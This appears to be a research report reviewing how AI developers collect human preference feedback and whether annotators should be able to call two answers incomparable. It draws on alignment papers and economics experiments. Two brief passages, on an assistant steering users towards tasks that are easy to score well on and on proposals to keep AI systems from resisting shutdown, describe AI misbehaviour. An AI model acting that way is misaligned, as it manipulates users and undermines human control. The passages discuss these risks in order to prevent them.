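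Some alignment researchers suggest that feedback should be natural to give, informative about people's values, and usable for training. An open text box is natural and informative, but they doubt that current methods can train on it. Asking people to sort answers alphabetically would be natural and usable but reveal nothing about their values. Asking them to rank neural networks by inspecting the weights would produce usable data, but nobody could do it sensibly. By these criteria, a forced choice between answers that a person finds incomparable is usable, but it is neither natural nor very informative.

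Conitzer and colleagues would let people choose their own feedback format. An evaluator could approve or reject answers, compare them in pairs, rank only some of them, or give a rating such as "between 7 and 9". She could also write comments for a language model to interpret as a partial ordering. For example, she might write that a blunt answer and a kind one are good in different ways, but that correcting the blunt one clearly improved it. The model could then rank the corrected answer above the original blunt one and leave the kind one unranked, as she intended.

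Conitzer and colleagues' proposal allows for incomparability, but they do not say whether an unranked pair means that the options are tied, that they are incomparable, or that the evaluator never compared them. Someone who ranks three answers out of ten may not have read the other seven.

Interval ratings cannot record the judge's view, even if she rates each answer by the range of total scores it gets as her weight for accuracy varies from 50% to 70%.

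| Answer | Lowest total | Highest total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| A+ | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| B | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| B+ | 5.35 | 6.25 |

All four ranges overlap. If the developer ranks one answer above another only when their ranges do not overlap, no answers are ranked, and the judge's firm preference for A+ over A is lost. If the developer instead compares the lowest totals and the highest totals, the developer gets a complete ranking, A+ then B+ then B then A, most of which the judge would reject. The ranges do not record that the weights that favour A count against B.

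The rule of separate ranges fails whatever numbers are chosen. Suppose A+'s range lies wholly above A's, and B+'s lies wholly above B's. If A's range ends no higher than B's, then B+'s range also lies wholly above A's. If B's range ends lower, then A+'s range lies wholly above B's. Either way, the ratings imply a preference that the judge denies, just as a threshold on a single scale did.

Conitzer and colleagues face a larger difficulty after collecting the feedback. They would train a model to give each answer a numerical rating based on an evaluator's comments, the prompt, the possible answers and some facts about the evaluator. Numerical ratings let them combine feedback in many forms. But rating every answer also makes every pair comparable, so this step would lose the incomparability that the partial ordering preserved.

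Conitzer and colleagues treat hesitation as a problem worth studying. They cite the *Indecision Modeling* work on kidney allocation, in which people became indecisive over moral questions, and ask whether developers should correct for such effects. To do so, developers must assume that the behaviour hides a person's true values. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether those values correspond to anything real, whether a correction might remove useful information, and whether someone could abuse it to remove inconvenient feedback. Forced choice seems to be a correction of this kind, though they do not mention it at this point. It happens before anyone has recorded the hesitation, so nobody can check afterwards what it removed.

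A psychophysicist would object to letting people choose their own format. Cautious evaluators would probably submit partial rankings and bold ones would submit picks, even if they saw the same differences between the answers. The developer would then have to separate caution from judgement, a problem that forced choice was meant to avoid. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not test how people would use the options.

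### Criteria for good feedback

Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, give a more detailed account of what a format should achieve. They surveyed 141 papers published between 2008 and 2024 and classified feedback along nine dimensions. These include whether a person evaluates what a system did, instructs it, or describes something relevant, and whether she comments on a whole answer or on one feature of it.

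They drew seven quality criteria from the same literature. The last column below extends their work by applying each criterion to a forced pick by the diabetes judge, an application they do not report.

| Criterion | What it concerns | A forced pick between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Expressiveness | Whether people can convey what they mean | Poor, since her answer is missing |
| Ease | Time and mental effort | One press, though perhaps after a long struggle |
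| Definiteness | Whether the uncertainty is known | Poor, since the pick hides her doubt |
| Context independence | Whether the feedback makes sense without outside information | Depends on how fully the instructions say what matters |
| Precision | Accuracy and consistency | Poor, since she might pick differently tomorrow |
| Unbiasedness | Freedom from systematic distortion | Unknown, since she may fall back on habits such as favouring longer answers |
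| Informativeness | How much a model can learn | Low for this pair |

The criteria conflict, because a format that lets people say more usually takes more effort. Metz and colleagues think simple feedback can suit tasks with a clearly defined outcome, such as putting dirty dishes in a dishwasher, while open-ended tasks such as writing a story need richer feedback. Defenders of forced choice can accept this and add that thousands of quick picks may teach a model more than a few hundred careful descriptions.

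Metz and colleagues checked their framework by building it into software and interviewing experts. These checks can show whether the categories fit the kinds of feedback people give, but not whether richer feedback trains better models, so the paper does not settle that dispute. They hypothesize that people will find instructions and descriptions more expressive.

The framework is meant to broaden feedback well beyond pairwise picks, but its formal definitions let a comparison between targets take only three values, written >, < and =. A processed piece of feedback then assigns a real number to whatever it is about. The framework can therefore represent a tie but not incomparability, and adding a fourth symbol for it would not be enough, because no real number could stand for it.

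Evaluators might be able to report that two answers are good in conflicting ways through what Metz and colleagues call "meta-level" feedback, which describes the circumstances of a judgement and does not translate into a reward. Their example is a person who mentions that her eyesight is bad, so she may confuse small objects. A developer could use such remarks to decide how much weight to give an evaluator's choice, but would need to ask for them. Metz and colleagues note that when comments are optional, developers can read silence as agreement, so an evaluator who was torn but didn't comment would be counted as approving.

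### One number for each answer

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make the most direct attack on completeness in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that a single reward number cannot represent the incomplete preferences people have when their values lack a common scale. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country where she would have material security but no political freedom. If she cannot rank the two, she has a "preferential gap", their term for incomparability.

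Tan and colleagues distinguish reward functions from utility functions. A reward function usually scores each moment and adds up the scores, so it has difficulty representing preferences about how events fit together, such as wanting to keep a promise. A utility function can score a whole history at once, so it can account for whether the promise was kept. But it still gives each history a single number, which means any two histories must be ranked or tied and can't be incomparable. Tan and colleagues conclude that utility functions are at best approximations of what people prefer, and they cite empirical studies as evidence that people do have incomplete preferences.

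In Aumann's theory, a complete ranking can approximate incomplete preferences and still agree with every preference a person has, so problems arise only when a system acts on the extra rankings. Tan and colleagues worry that such a system might steadily promote some outcomes over others before people have formed a preference between them, for instance by steering users towards particular careers. Training can also magnify small differences in reward. Under the formula behind DPO, with $\beta=0.1$, a reward difference of 0.2 shifts two equally likely answers to odds of about 7.4 to 1. If that difference came from people choosing at random, the system would heavily favour an answer that nobody had judged better.

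Tan and colleagues aim this argument at reward and utility functions, and they criticise RLHF and DPO for assuming them. They do not single out the lack of an "incomparable" option for annotators. The two issues are closely connected, though, because a dataset in which every pair has a winner cannot show a model which pairs people find incomparable.

They suggest several replacements for the single score:

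- A vector-valued reward keeps a separate number for each value, such as 7 for accuracy and 3 for kindness.
- A conditional preference network records what a person prefers on one feature, given the others.
- An interval-valued utility assigns a range, although ranges cannot express the judge's preferences if developers compare them in either of the ways described above.

They also propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options on each value separately, then weighs the values against each other as far as she can, which may leave some pairs unranked, and then decides. The diabetes judge first scores the options for accuracy and kindness, then ranks A+ above A but leaves B unranked against both, and finally may send either A+ or B. Sets of utility functions describe the result of the second stage, while the three-stage model also describes how she reached it.

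Tan and colleagues also apply incomparability to the preferences of AI systems themselves. An assistant that adds up reward across all the tasks a user gives it has an incentive to steer her towards tasks that are easy to score well on. It would have no such incentive if its preferences were complete within a given sequence of tasks but left different sequences incomparable. They adapt this idea from the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal for keeping AI systems from resisting shutdown, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build such an assistant at scale. The approach would not require annotators to have incomplete preferences, so evidence about people's choices cannot show whether it would work.

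Some critics of using a single score make concessions that suggest the strongest defence of it. They accept that people are usually willing to trade off their values within a particular context, and that reward functions are useful because they are compact. A full list of comparisons between possible histories would be enormous and would give no guidance in a new situation. A more specific question can give annotators the context they need. A reward model also reads the prompt, so it can learn to weigh accuracy more heavily in a question about insulin than in a request for comfort. A developer can therefore give each answer one score without committing to the same trade-off between values in every context.

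The defence fails only for people who still cannot rank the answers once the context is clear. The damage from the single score therefore depends on how common such people are, and on whether a wrong habit would matter for the answers they leave unranked.

### When an agent has to act on conflicting values

Keeping a separate score for each value postpones the choice between them. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) studies an agent that must act although its designer is unsure which ethical theory is right. The paper uses two theories: utilitarianism, which here counts all the people harmed, and deontology, which judges actions by rules and here counts only harm that the agent causes.

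Each moral theory $i$ gives an action a value $W_i$, and the designer gives the theory a credence $C_i$, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The obvious method, choosing the action with the highest total $\sum_i C_iW_i$, depends on how the theories' units compare. Nobody knows how many units of utilitarian value equal one unit of deontological value, and changing the units can change the choice.

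In one of the paper's dilemmas, a runaway trolley is heading for a group of people, six in the example below. The agent can push a large man onto the track to stop the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing. The values in the first two columns come from the paper. The rest follow from them if the agent has equal credence in both theories and never faces any other situation.

| Action | Utilitarian value | Deontological value | Sum | Sum with deontological values multiplied by ten | Sum after variance normalisation |
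|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | −5 | −41 | −0.45 |
| Divert the trolley | −2 | −1 | −3 | −12 | 0.86 |
| Do nothing | −6 | 0 | −6 | −6 | −0.41 |

Diverting the trolley has the higher simple sum. Multiplying the deontological values by ten doesn't change that theory's preferences, but doing nothing now has the higher sum.

Ecoffet and Lehman replace the sum with voting, so that a theory's influence depends on its credence and not on its units. In their first scheme, Nash voting, a separate neural network for each theory votes for or against every action. The networks have equal voting budgets, each vote uses up part of the budget, and the agent weights the votes by credence. Each network learns to vote in the way that best serves its theory.

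Their second scheme, variance voting, leaves no room for tactics. It rescales each theory's values by how widely they usually spread, then chooses the action with the highest

$$\sum_i C_i\,\frac{Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s)}{\sigma_i}.$$

Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is the expected value of action $a$ in situation $s$ under theory $i$, including later consequences. The average of these values over the available actions is $\mu_i(s)$, and $\sigma_i$ measures their spread around that average. Multiplying all of a theory's values by ten also multiplies its spread by ten, so the result stays the same. In the example, diverting the trolley wins whenever the credence in utilitarianism is between about 24% and 79%.

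The experiments trained agents on small grid versions of the trolley problem. In the three-way dilemma, Nash voting almost never chose the compromise of diverting the trolley, and instead took the action favoured by the theory with slightly more credence. In a simpler dilemma with one bystander, the theory with more credence also prevailed however many people were in danger, because each network used its whole voting budget on its preferred action. Facing two dilemmas in a row made the agent somewhat more sensitive to the number of people in danger, since the networks then had a reason to save votes. Variance voting chose the compromise in the three-way dilemma, and it responded to the number of people in danger whether the agent faced one simpler dilemma or two.

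Variance voting has a different flaw. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that harms a huge number of people. Both theories rank it last, and the agent never chose it, but adding it often switched the agent from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. The doomsday action spreads the utilitarian values so widely that the gap between the other two actions becomes tiny by comparison. If the agent only ever faced the one-bystander dilemma with six people in danger, utilitarianism would need a credence above 50% to prevail without the doomsday action and about 86% with it.

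Some such flaw is hard to avoid. Arrow's theorem, a result in social choice, says that any deterministic voting method other than a dictatorship must break at least one of two conditions: it should not choose an option if every voter prefers a particular alternative, and adding an option should not change the choice between the others. Variance voting satisfies the first and breaks the second. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting does the reverse.

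Choosing at random avoids the theorem, and defenders of incomparability sometimes suggest it for a chatbot with two unranked answers. Ecoffet and Lehman raise two objections. An agent that picks a theory at random and follows it will never choose an option that scores 99 out of 100 on every theory if each theory gives 100 to a different option. The agent will also follow a theory with a credence of 0.1% about once in a thousand decisions, so if that theory recommends a catastrophic action, the catastrophe becomes likely over a long enough run. The second objection has little force for a choice between two acceptable diabetes answers. The first does apply, because a chatbot that chose at random between a blunt answer and a kind one would never send an answer that is nearly as good by both standards.

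These experiments illustrate how the schemes work but are weak evidence of how they would perform elsewhere. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant once, in very simple environments, with values written in by hand.

They call the theories incomparable, but in this report's terms the theories are incommensurable. They assume that each theory gives a complete ranking of actions, and their agent always reaches a decision. They do not discuss annotators, but if an annotator torn between values resembles their agent, her forced choice is the result of an internal vote whose rules nobody has seen. That choice might reflect only the value she holds slightly more strongly. It might also depend on the other answers on the screen, so that one dangerous answer in a batch of nine changes how she ranks two good ones.

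Ecoffet and Lehman raise the main doubt about their own approach: a common scale may be difficult rather than impossible to find. Researchers could ask people for values directly, or ask what an agent should do in many dilemmas and infer the scale from the answers. The second method would learn the exchange rate from choices, much as RLHF does. It would work for people who have an exchange rate, but it would assign the diabetes judge a precise rate when she has only a range.

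### Merging people who disagree

In most preference datasets, the conflicting values come from different people. Casper and colleagues cite three projects in which annotators agreed with one another, or with researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time. Standard reward models treat the disagreements as noise, so majority views displace minority ones. Casper and colleagues list this problem separately from the difficulty of representing one person's preferences, which change with time and context.

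Binary choices alone may not reveal what kinds of people are in a group of annotators. Casper and colleagues cite a proof that nobody can recover a mixture of reward functions from binary preferences without more context. Suppose half of one group ranks three answers X, Y, Z, and the other half ranks them Z, Y, X. In a second group, half rank them Y, X, Z, and half Z, X, Y. Every pair splits evenly in both groups, so the pooled choices are the same, even though the compromise that nobody puts last is Y in the first group and X in the second.

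Knowing which picks came from the same annotator would separate these two groups. It would not as easily separate the picks of one person who follows accuracy in some and kindness in others, since they are all recorded under her name. This is an inference from the result about mixtures, but it fits Flanigan and Si's description of a person with several priorities.

Conitzer and colleagues want developers to combine preferences openly, using a rule they have chosen and can defend. They give an example with 23 voters and three options, here called P, Q and R.

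| Number of voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | P, Q, R |
| 4 | P, R, Q |
| 9 | Q, R, P |
| 4 | R, P, Q |
| 2 | R, Q, P |

Three reasonable voting rules produce three different winners. R wins under Borda count, which awards points for each voter's first and second places. Instant runoff eliminates R for having the fewest first places, and P then beats Q by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs uses pairwise majorities, which here form a cycle: P beats Q by 12 to 11, Q beats R by 13 to 10, and R beats P by 15 to 8. It discards the narrowest result, P's win over Q, so Q wins.

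All 23 voters had complete rankings, so letting them call options incomparable would not have settled the dispute, which is about whose preferences should count and how. Conitzer and colleagues propose either merging the rankings of a jury before training, or modelling individuals and simulating a collective choice. Some of their rules can select several answers, which a chatbot could then present together. A defender of current practice can reply that every developer has to use some rule, and that changing the rule doesn't require changing the screen annotators see. Casper and colleagues concede that no method can align one system with groups whose views truly conflict, but they add that democracies face the same problem and people still tend to find democracies more acceptable than the alternatives.

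An "incomparable" button would still help a developer distinguish people who disagree with each other from people who are torn between the options. The developer could then avoid holding a vote among people who have no preference.

Conitzer and colleagues also describe a design in which the "voters" are ethical principles instead of people. Evaluators would justify each ranking by how well the answers satisfy principles from a fixed list. The system would learn a separate rating for each principle, and then learn how to combine the ratings. The judge could record that A is more accurate and B is kinder, so the data would show her conflict. But the design also requires an overall ranking, which she doesn't have.

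### Changing the button and the score together

Only some of these critics' complaints are about forcing people to choose.

| Work | Main target | Treatment of incomparable options | What an "incomparable" button would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | Missing intensity, single rewards and pooling | Absent from their account of comparisons | Add a missing answer, but not intensity |
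| Conitzer and colleagues | Pooling, and the choice of format | Allow partial orderings, then convert them to numbers | Separate hesitation from disagreement |
| Metz and colleagues | Narrow formats | Allow only better, worse and equal | Make feedback more expressive |
| Tan and colleagues | The single score | Discuss them explicitly as preferential gaps | Supply data for a richer model |
| Ecoffet and Lehman | Adding values without a common scale | Assume each theory ranks everything | Little, since the agent must still act |

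Changing only the screen would achieve little, because a reward model with one score per answer would still rank the pairs that annotators leave unranked. Changing only the model has a less obvious problem. Suppose a developer adopts a vector-valued reward and tries to learn the range of weights the diabetes judge gives to accuracy. Her true range is 50% to 70%, but her screen has only two buttons, so she tosses a coin whenever B is in the pair.

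| Her two picks | What the model infers about her weight for accuracy |
|---|---|
| B over A, B over A+ | Below about 56% |
| B over A, A+ over B | Between about 56% and 62.5% |
| A over B, A+ over B | Above 62.5% |
| A over B, B over A+ | Above 62.5% and below about 56%, which is impossible |

None of the first three conclusions covers her whole range, and the fourth contradicts itself. A model that allows for noise could accommodate the contradiction, but it would treat her hesitation as repeated mistakes about a weight she does not have.

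## Whether declining to choose differs from a tie

Giving the diabetes judge more buttons helps only if people would use them to report different things. If everyone who declines to choose means that the options are about equal, a tie button is enough, and a Rao–Kupper or Davidson model can handle the answers. But if some people mean that they cannot rank the options, their answers are wrongly recorded as ties. Few people could explain which of the two they mean, so economists have looked for a difference in their behavior.

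### How a third option separates ties from gaps

Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, points out that the usual inference that a chosen option is at least as good as the other depends on preferences being complete. If they are incomplete, someone may choose A over B only because they had to choose something.

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness*, argue that the judge's other choices can help distinguish a tie from incomparability. By their criterion, two options are tied only if she prefers neither and each compares in the same way with every third option. A and B fail this criterion because she prefers A+ to A but not to B. The criterion generalizes the small-improvement test, since the third option need not be an improved version of either. An answer that scores 3 for accuracy and 7.5 for kindness would also show that A and B are not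 tied, because she ranks it below B but cannot rank it against A.

The criterion changes which choices count as mistakes. Suppose the judge may mark every answer she would accept.

| Answers on offer | Answers she accepts |
|---|---|
| A, A+ | A+ |
| A, B | A, B |
| A+, B | A+, B |
| A, A+, B | A+, B |

Her choices in the last row violate economists' standard consistency rule, the weak axiom of revealed preference. She accepted A when B was available, and she accepts B from the larger set, so the rule requires her to accept A there too. Under Eliaz and Ok's relaxed version, she must accept A from the larger set only if, for each answer she accepts there, she has at some point accepted A when that answer was available. She has never accepted A when A+ was available, so her choices are consistent under this version, and they reveal a gap.

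The criterion needs suitable third options. If she were only ever shown answers A and B, there would be no third option to distinguish them, and the criterion would count them as tied. It also rests on assumptions about how a rational person chooses. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) sets out these assumptions for arguments of this type.

### When the same person chooses again and again

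Annotators usually pick one answer rather than marking all the acceptable ones. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, adapt the criterion to someone who makes single picks repeatedly. She prefers one option to another if she picks it every time she chooses between them. Two options are tied if she sometimes picks each, and any third option that always beats or always loses to one of them does the same against the other.

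One of Ok and Tserenjigmid's examples has the same structure as the diabetes case. A person always picks Y over Z, but splits evenly between X and Y and between X and Z. Ties alone cannot explain this, because X would have to tie with both Y and Z even though she prefers Y to Z. They think it more reasonable to conclude that she cannot rank X against the other two. In the diabetes case, B corresponds to X, A+ to Y, and A to Z.

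This version of the test does not work if the judge occasionally slips. If she picks A+ over A only nine times in ten, she counts as having no preference between them. Each answer now sometimes beats each of the others, so all three pass as tied. Picks that follow the Bradley–Terry model also always pass, because the model gives every option some chance of winning. Ok and Tserenjigmid warn that passing is weak evidence that a person's picks vary because she chooses randomly between ties. Failing does rule this out as the only cause.

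Another of their tests takes account of how often she picks each option. It checks whether she could have a complete ranking but occasionally try lower-ranked options, with worse ones tried less often. An even split would then mean a tie, so B must tie with both A and A+. But if she also favours A+ over A, both in the pair and when she can choose from all three, A+ must rank above A. These requirements conflict, so the noisy judge correctly fails the test.

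This second test is better suited to people whose choices are noisy, but it needs accurate frequencies. Over 20 repetitions of a pair, the standard error of an even split is about 11 percentage points, too large to distinguish 50% from 60%. An annotator who had read the same two long answers 20 times would also remember her earlier picks. She might repeat them to be consistent, and her frequencies would then be weak evidence of her preference.

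### Deferring when options conflict

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir (1992), in *Choice under Conflict*, let people leave without choosing. They were testing the theory that people give each option a value and take the one with the highest. If the theory is right, adding or improving an option cannot make people less willing to choose, because the best option available is at least as good as before. In several studies, they found that these changes could make people more likely to put off the decision, look for something else, or take a default.

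*Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993) illustrates the effect with a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to a bookstore to buy an encyclopedia. He found two attractive ones, could not decide between them and bought neither, although he would happily have bought either if it had been the only one there. If he had thought them equally good, he could have picked either one.

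Dhar (1997), in *Consumer Preference for a No Choice Option*, contrasts two explanations of such behaviour. According to the theory of rational search, shoppers should decline when no option is attractive or when they are likely to find something better by looking further. On the psychological account, they decline to avoid a difficult trade-off. Schelling's behaviour could fit either, since he might have concluded from finding a second good encyclopedia that other shops were worth a visit. An annotator has less reason to search, because she is comparing two finished answers and won't get a better pair by declining.

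People also defer more often when options are close in attractiveness, according to *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* (2015), as we would expect if they were declining because of near-ties. The psychologist Sudeep Bhatia told Medical Xpress (2016) that the findings follow from a simple model in which people defer if they have not chosen by a certain time. This explanation covers both cases, because a near-tie and a conflict between values can each use up that time. An annotator paid a fixed fee per comparison has a reason to limit her time on each one, so she may decline pairs that she could have ranked with a few more minutes' thought.

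### Charging people for not choosing

A person who thinks two options are equally good has no reason to pay to avoid picking one. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues used this idea in two laboratory experiments at the University of St Andrews, reported in *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022). Subjects saw all 26 possible menus of two to five headsets from a set of five. The headsets cost about the same but differed in ways that made them hard to compare. For example, one was wireless but came from a less familiar brand.

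Half of the design was an ordinary forced choice. In the other half, subjects could answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the experimenters drew one menu for each subject and asked for a final choice from it. One subject in four won the headset. A winner who had deferred at that menu lost £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second. A winner who changed an earlier choice lost £4 or £6.

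About a third of the subjects who could defer did so at least once, and those subjects deferred at nearly half the menus. Costa-Gomes and colleagues then looked for cycles in the remaining choices, such as choosing one headset over another from one menu and reversing the choice at the next. They also gave everyone a questionnaire about their general indecisiveness.

| Subjects with no cycles in their picks | Forced to choose | Free to defer |
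|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 57% of 128 | 71% of 154 |
| Least indecisive third | 70% of 40 | 72% of 57 |
| Most indecisive third | 47% of 49 | 78% of 49 |

The difference across all participants is statistically significant at the 5% level when the two experiments are combined, but not in either experiment alone. The bottom two rows are more persuasive, because the benefit appears only among people who describe themselves as indecisive. That pattern fits the idea that forcing people to choose makes them report preferences they do not have.

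Some of the advantage, however, arises because people who defer make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the share of simulated subjects who would avoid cycles while choosing at random from the same menus. That share is almost zero for forced subjects and about 10% for those who could defer. The correction leaves 57% for forced subjects and 61% for the others, reducing the gap from 14 points to about 4. The gap among indecisive subjects would probably shrink too if they deferred more often.

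Better consistency doesn't distinguish gaps from ties either. Bouacida suggests that making people pick a single option may cause inconsistent choices, but this could happen with ties too. Someone who finds three headsets equally good and has to name one each time will soon contradict herself. The stronger evidence for gaps is that people gave up money to defer, but deferring cost less than a penny on average because only one subject in four could win and only one menu counted. Some subjects may have been willing to pay that to save a few seconds' thought.

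The first experiment suggests that many did use the option for something else. It included menus with a single headset, where there was nothing to compare and no reason to defer. Of the 147 subjects who were free to defer and had passed a quiz on the instructions, 58 (about 40%) deferred at least once on these menus. Costa-Gomes and colleagues left them out of the main analysis, though they report stronger results with them included. Annotators might well press an "incomparable" button for reasons that also have nothing to do with comparability.

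Subjects do not seem to have deferred because they wanted more information. Those in the first experiment knew they could try the headsets before their final choice, while those in the second learned nothing new by waiting, yet both groups deferred at about the same rate.

For more than 80% of the subjects who deferred, a model with an incomplete ranking fitted better than one with a complete ranking. In the incomplete-ranking model, a person picks an option if it beats everything else on the menu and otherwise defers. The comparison favours this model because someone with a complete ranking would never defer, so each deferral counts as an error for the complete-ranking model. The incomplete-ranking model explained every decision for only 30% of these subjects.

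In one of those records, treating deferral as incomparability gives a different result from the Eliaz–Ok criterion. The subject preferred headsets V and Z to both W and Y, preferred X to Y, and could not rank X against V, W or Z. The subject deferred when offered only V and Z, so Costa-Gomes and colleagues treat those two as incomparable. Under Eliaz and Ok's criterion they would be tied, because V and Z compare in the same way with W, X and Y. V and X are incomparable under both methods, because the subject preferred V to W but did not prefer X to W. Offering a slightly better version of V might have settled whether V and Z were tied or incomparable, but the experiment had only five fixed headsets.

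Defenders of forced choice can also point out that the odds of a forced subject choosing inconsistently fell by about 5% with each new menu, while subjects who were not forced to choose showed no clear change. When Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded everyone's first five decisions, the 14-point gap fell to 8. Annotators make hundreds of comparisons, so much of the early inconsistency might disappear. But an annotator can become consistent by adopting a simple rule, such as always favouring accuracy, without learning how she would trade accuracy against kindness. Shafir and colleagues argue that people who must choose often construct reasons to resolve the conflict, and such a rule would give her a reason.

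### Letting people select several options

*Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2026) reports the most direct attempt to find both ties and gaps in the same people's preferences. The 282 subjects saw 50 menus made from six bundles of gift cards, each worth £20, and could select as many bundles from a menu as they liked. One group had to select at least one, while the other could put off the choice at a small expected cost.

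The payments gave subjects a reason to be honest about ties. If a subject selected some of the bundles and the experimenter later drew that menu, the subject could take any of those bundles without losing money. A subject who selected all the bundles received one at random. Someone who thought them equally good lost nothing, but someone with a favourite risked getting a worse one.

A person who selects two bundles may consider them tied or may be unable to rank them. Gerasimou therefore compared each subject's 50 decisions with three models. In the first, the person has a complete ranking and selects the best bundle or bundles. In the other two, she may be unable to rank some pairs. In the second model, she selects every bundle that no other bundle beats, so the analyst needs to see choices that include a third bundle to tell whether two bundles are tied or she cannot rank them. In the third,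 she selects only bundles that are at least as good as all the others and defers if there are none, so she selects both bundles if they are tied and defers if she cannot rank them.

About 55% of subjects fit one of the three models well. A complete ranking was the best explanation for 33% of all subjects and an incomplete one for 22%. Ties were common in both groups, and *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* reports that they made up to 19% of all possible comparisons on average. In an earlier version of the analysis, *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (2021), nearly two thirds of the subjects with incomplete rankings, or about one in seven of all subjects, showed a difference between ties and gaps in their rankings.

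This is good evidence that some people treat ties and gaps differently and that one extra button would mix the two. It is also reason for caution about how many would use a second button, since more people had a complete ranking than an incomplete one, and none of the models explained the other 45% well. People also have less reason to feel conflicted about gift cards than about a frightening diagnosis, so these shares may not carry over to annotation.

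### Choices between gambles

Most other experiments on incomplete preferences use gambles, and their results are mixed. Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe a design by Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer in which people could keep two options open for a week or commit immediately to a slightly improved version of either. Someone who considered the original options equally good should choose an improved one. Danan and Ziegelmeyer therefore interpret a preference for keeping both originals open as a sign that the person's preferences are incomplete.

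Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl asked people to choose between a lottery with known odds and a bet with unknown odds, or to let a random device decide. Half of the subjects chose the device more than once, in a pattern that Cettolin and Riedl say complete preferences cannot explain. In a follow-up experiment, half of the people who did this would never pay a small amount for the device, which is consistent with incomplete preferences. About a third would always pay, which suggests that they instead liked leaving the decision to chance.

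In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney designed an experiment to separate these explanations and found less support for incomplete preferences, which accounted for a small share of the observations. The main explanation was stochastic choice, meaning that people's choices vary from one occasion to the next.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues ran a third experiment, in Alicante, with all 15 pairs from a set of six lotteries. The people who deferred were more consistent than the rest, but those free to defer were no more consistent overall than those forced to choose. This result deserves as much attention as those from the headset experiments, because annotators usually see pairs too. The greater consistency of the people who deferred is weaker evidence than it looks, because they decided for themselves whether to defer.

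### Whether an extra answer invites people to stop trying

Survey researchers who favour offering a "no opinion" answer expect it to reduce meaningless answers from people who have no opinion, while critics of the option expect it to attract people who have an opinion but would rather not work it out, which is known as satisficing.

In 2002 Jon Krosnick and colleagues tested the two views with experiments in household surveys, and the results favoured the critics. Less educated people and people who put little effort into the survey chose the no-opinion option most often, and respondents chose it more late in the questionnaire than early on. Leaving it out did not make the recorded opinions less stable over time, although it should have if the option had mainly removed invented opinions.

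These results seem to conflict with the headset experiments because the two measure different things. A survey respondent who says "no opinion" about a tax may know little about it and may not have compared anything. The headset subjects had short descriptions of every option and might take a headset home. They also faced a charge for deferring, however small, while survey respondents faced none.

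Like the headset subjects, annotators can see both options, but their incentives are closer to those of survey respondents. They do not receive the answer they pick, and comparing two long texts takes far more work than comparing bullet points about headsets. Payment by the task rewards speed, but that alone does not favour an "incomparable" button, since pressing A at random is just as quick. The button becomes the safer way to avoid work if the developer checks picks against known answers but cannot check claims that a pair is incomparable.

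### One person who wavers or many who differ

Some researchers look for hard comparisons in the pooled choices of many people, without letting anyone decline to choose. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem*, shows how this can go wrong. In an experiment on snacks, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. No single Bradley–Terry scale can produce these figures, because if KitKat is above M&M's and M&M's are above fruit snacks, KitKat should beat fruit snacks more than 84% of the time.

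Si gives a population in which everyone has a complete ranking and nobody hesitates, yet the pooled figures are the same. An analyst who concludes from those figures that chocolate is hard to compare with fruit could therefore be wrong.

| Share of people | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks |
| 23% | Fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat |
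| 3% | KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's |

Differences between people cannot explain every pattern of choices. Suppose 90% choose A over B, 90% choose B over C, and only 60% choose A over C. If everyone had a fixed ranking, at least 80% would prefer both A to B and B to C, so at least 80% would choose A over C. Si proves that letting each person's choices vary does not explain the pattern either, as long as that variation depends only on a single scale. The pattern does fit one person who finds A and C especially hard to compare.

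Si turned this reasoning into a statistical test and applied it to the snack data and to an experiment in which people judged the similarity of images. In both, differences between people explained the choices better than hard comparisons did. The explanation based on differences fit more of the real data and would have fit less randomly generated data. Si's hard comparisons differ from incomparability, since one option may be better for the person who struggles to see it, but the warning applies to both.

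Suppose pooled labels for the diabetes answers show A+ beating A 90% of the time and B winning half the time against each. These figures could come from one torn judge, or from a crowd in which 45% rank the answers A+ > A > B, 45% rank them B > A+ > A, 5% rank them A > A+ > B, and 5% rank them B > A > A+. The small-improvement test therefore works only on a single person's labels, and preference datasets rarely contain enough labels from any one person.

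Si's results leave open whether individuals waver. Agranov and Ortoleva describe as a consistent finding that people often choose differently when they face the same options many times, a pattern that differences between people cannot explain. But wavering alone could reflect a tie, a gap in the person's preferences or a passing mood.

### Testing annotators

The headset and gift-card experiments did not involve people paid to judge long texts. A developer could run a similar test on annotators by mixing improved answers into their ordinary work. In the table, A+ and B+ are corrected versions of A and B. The table shows how an annotator who declines to rank A against B should respond to three related pairs, if she notices the corrections.

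| Why she declined A against B | A+ against A | A+ against B, and B+ against A |
|---|---|---|
| The two are exactly equal | Picks A+ | Picks the improved answer both times |
| The difference is too small to notice | Picks A+ | Picks the improved answer at least once |
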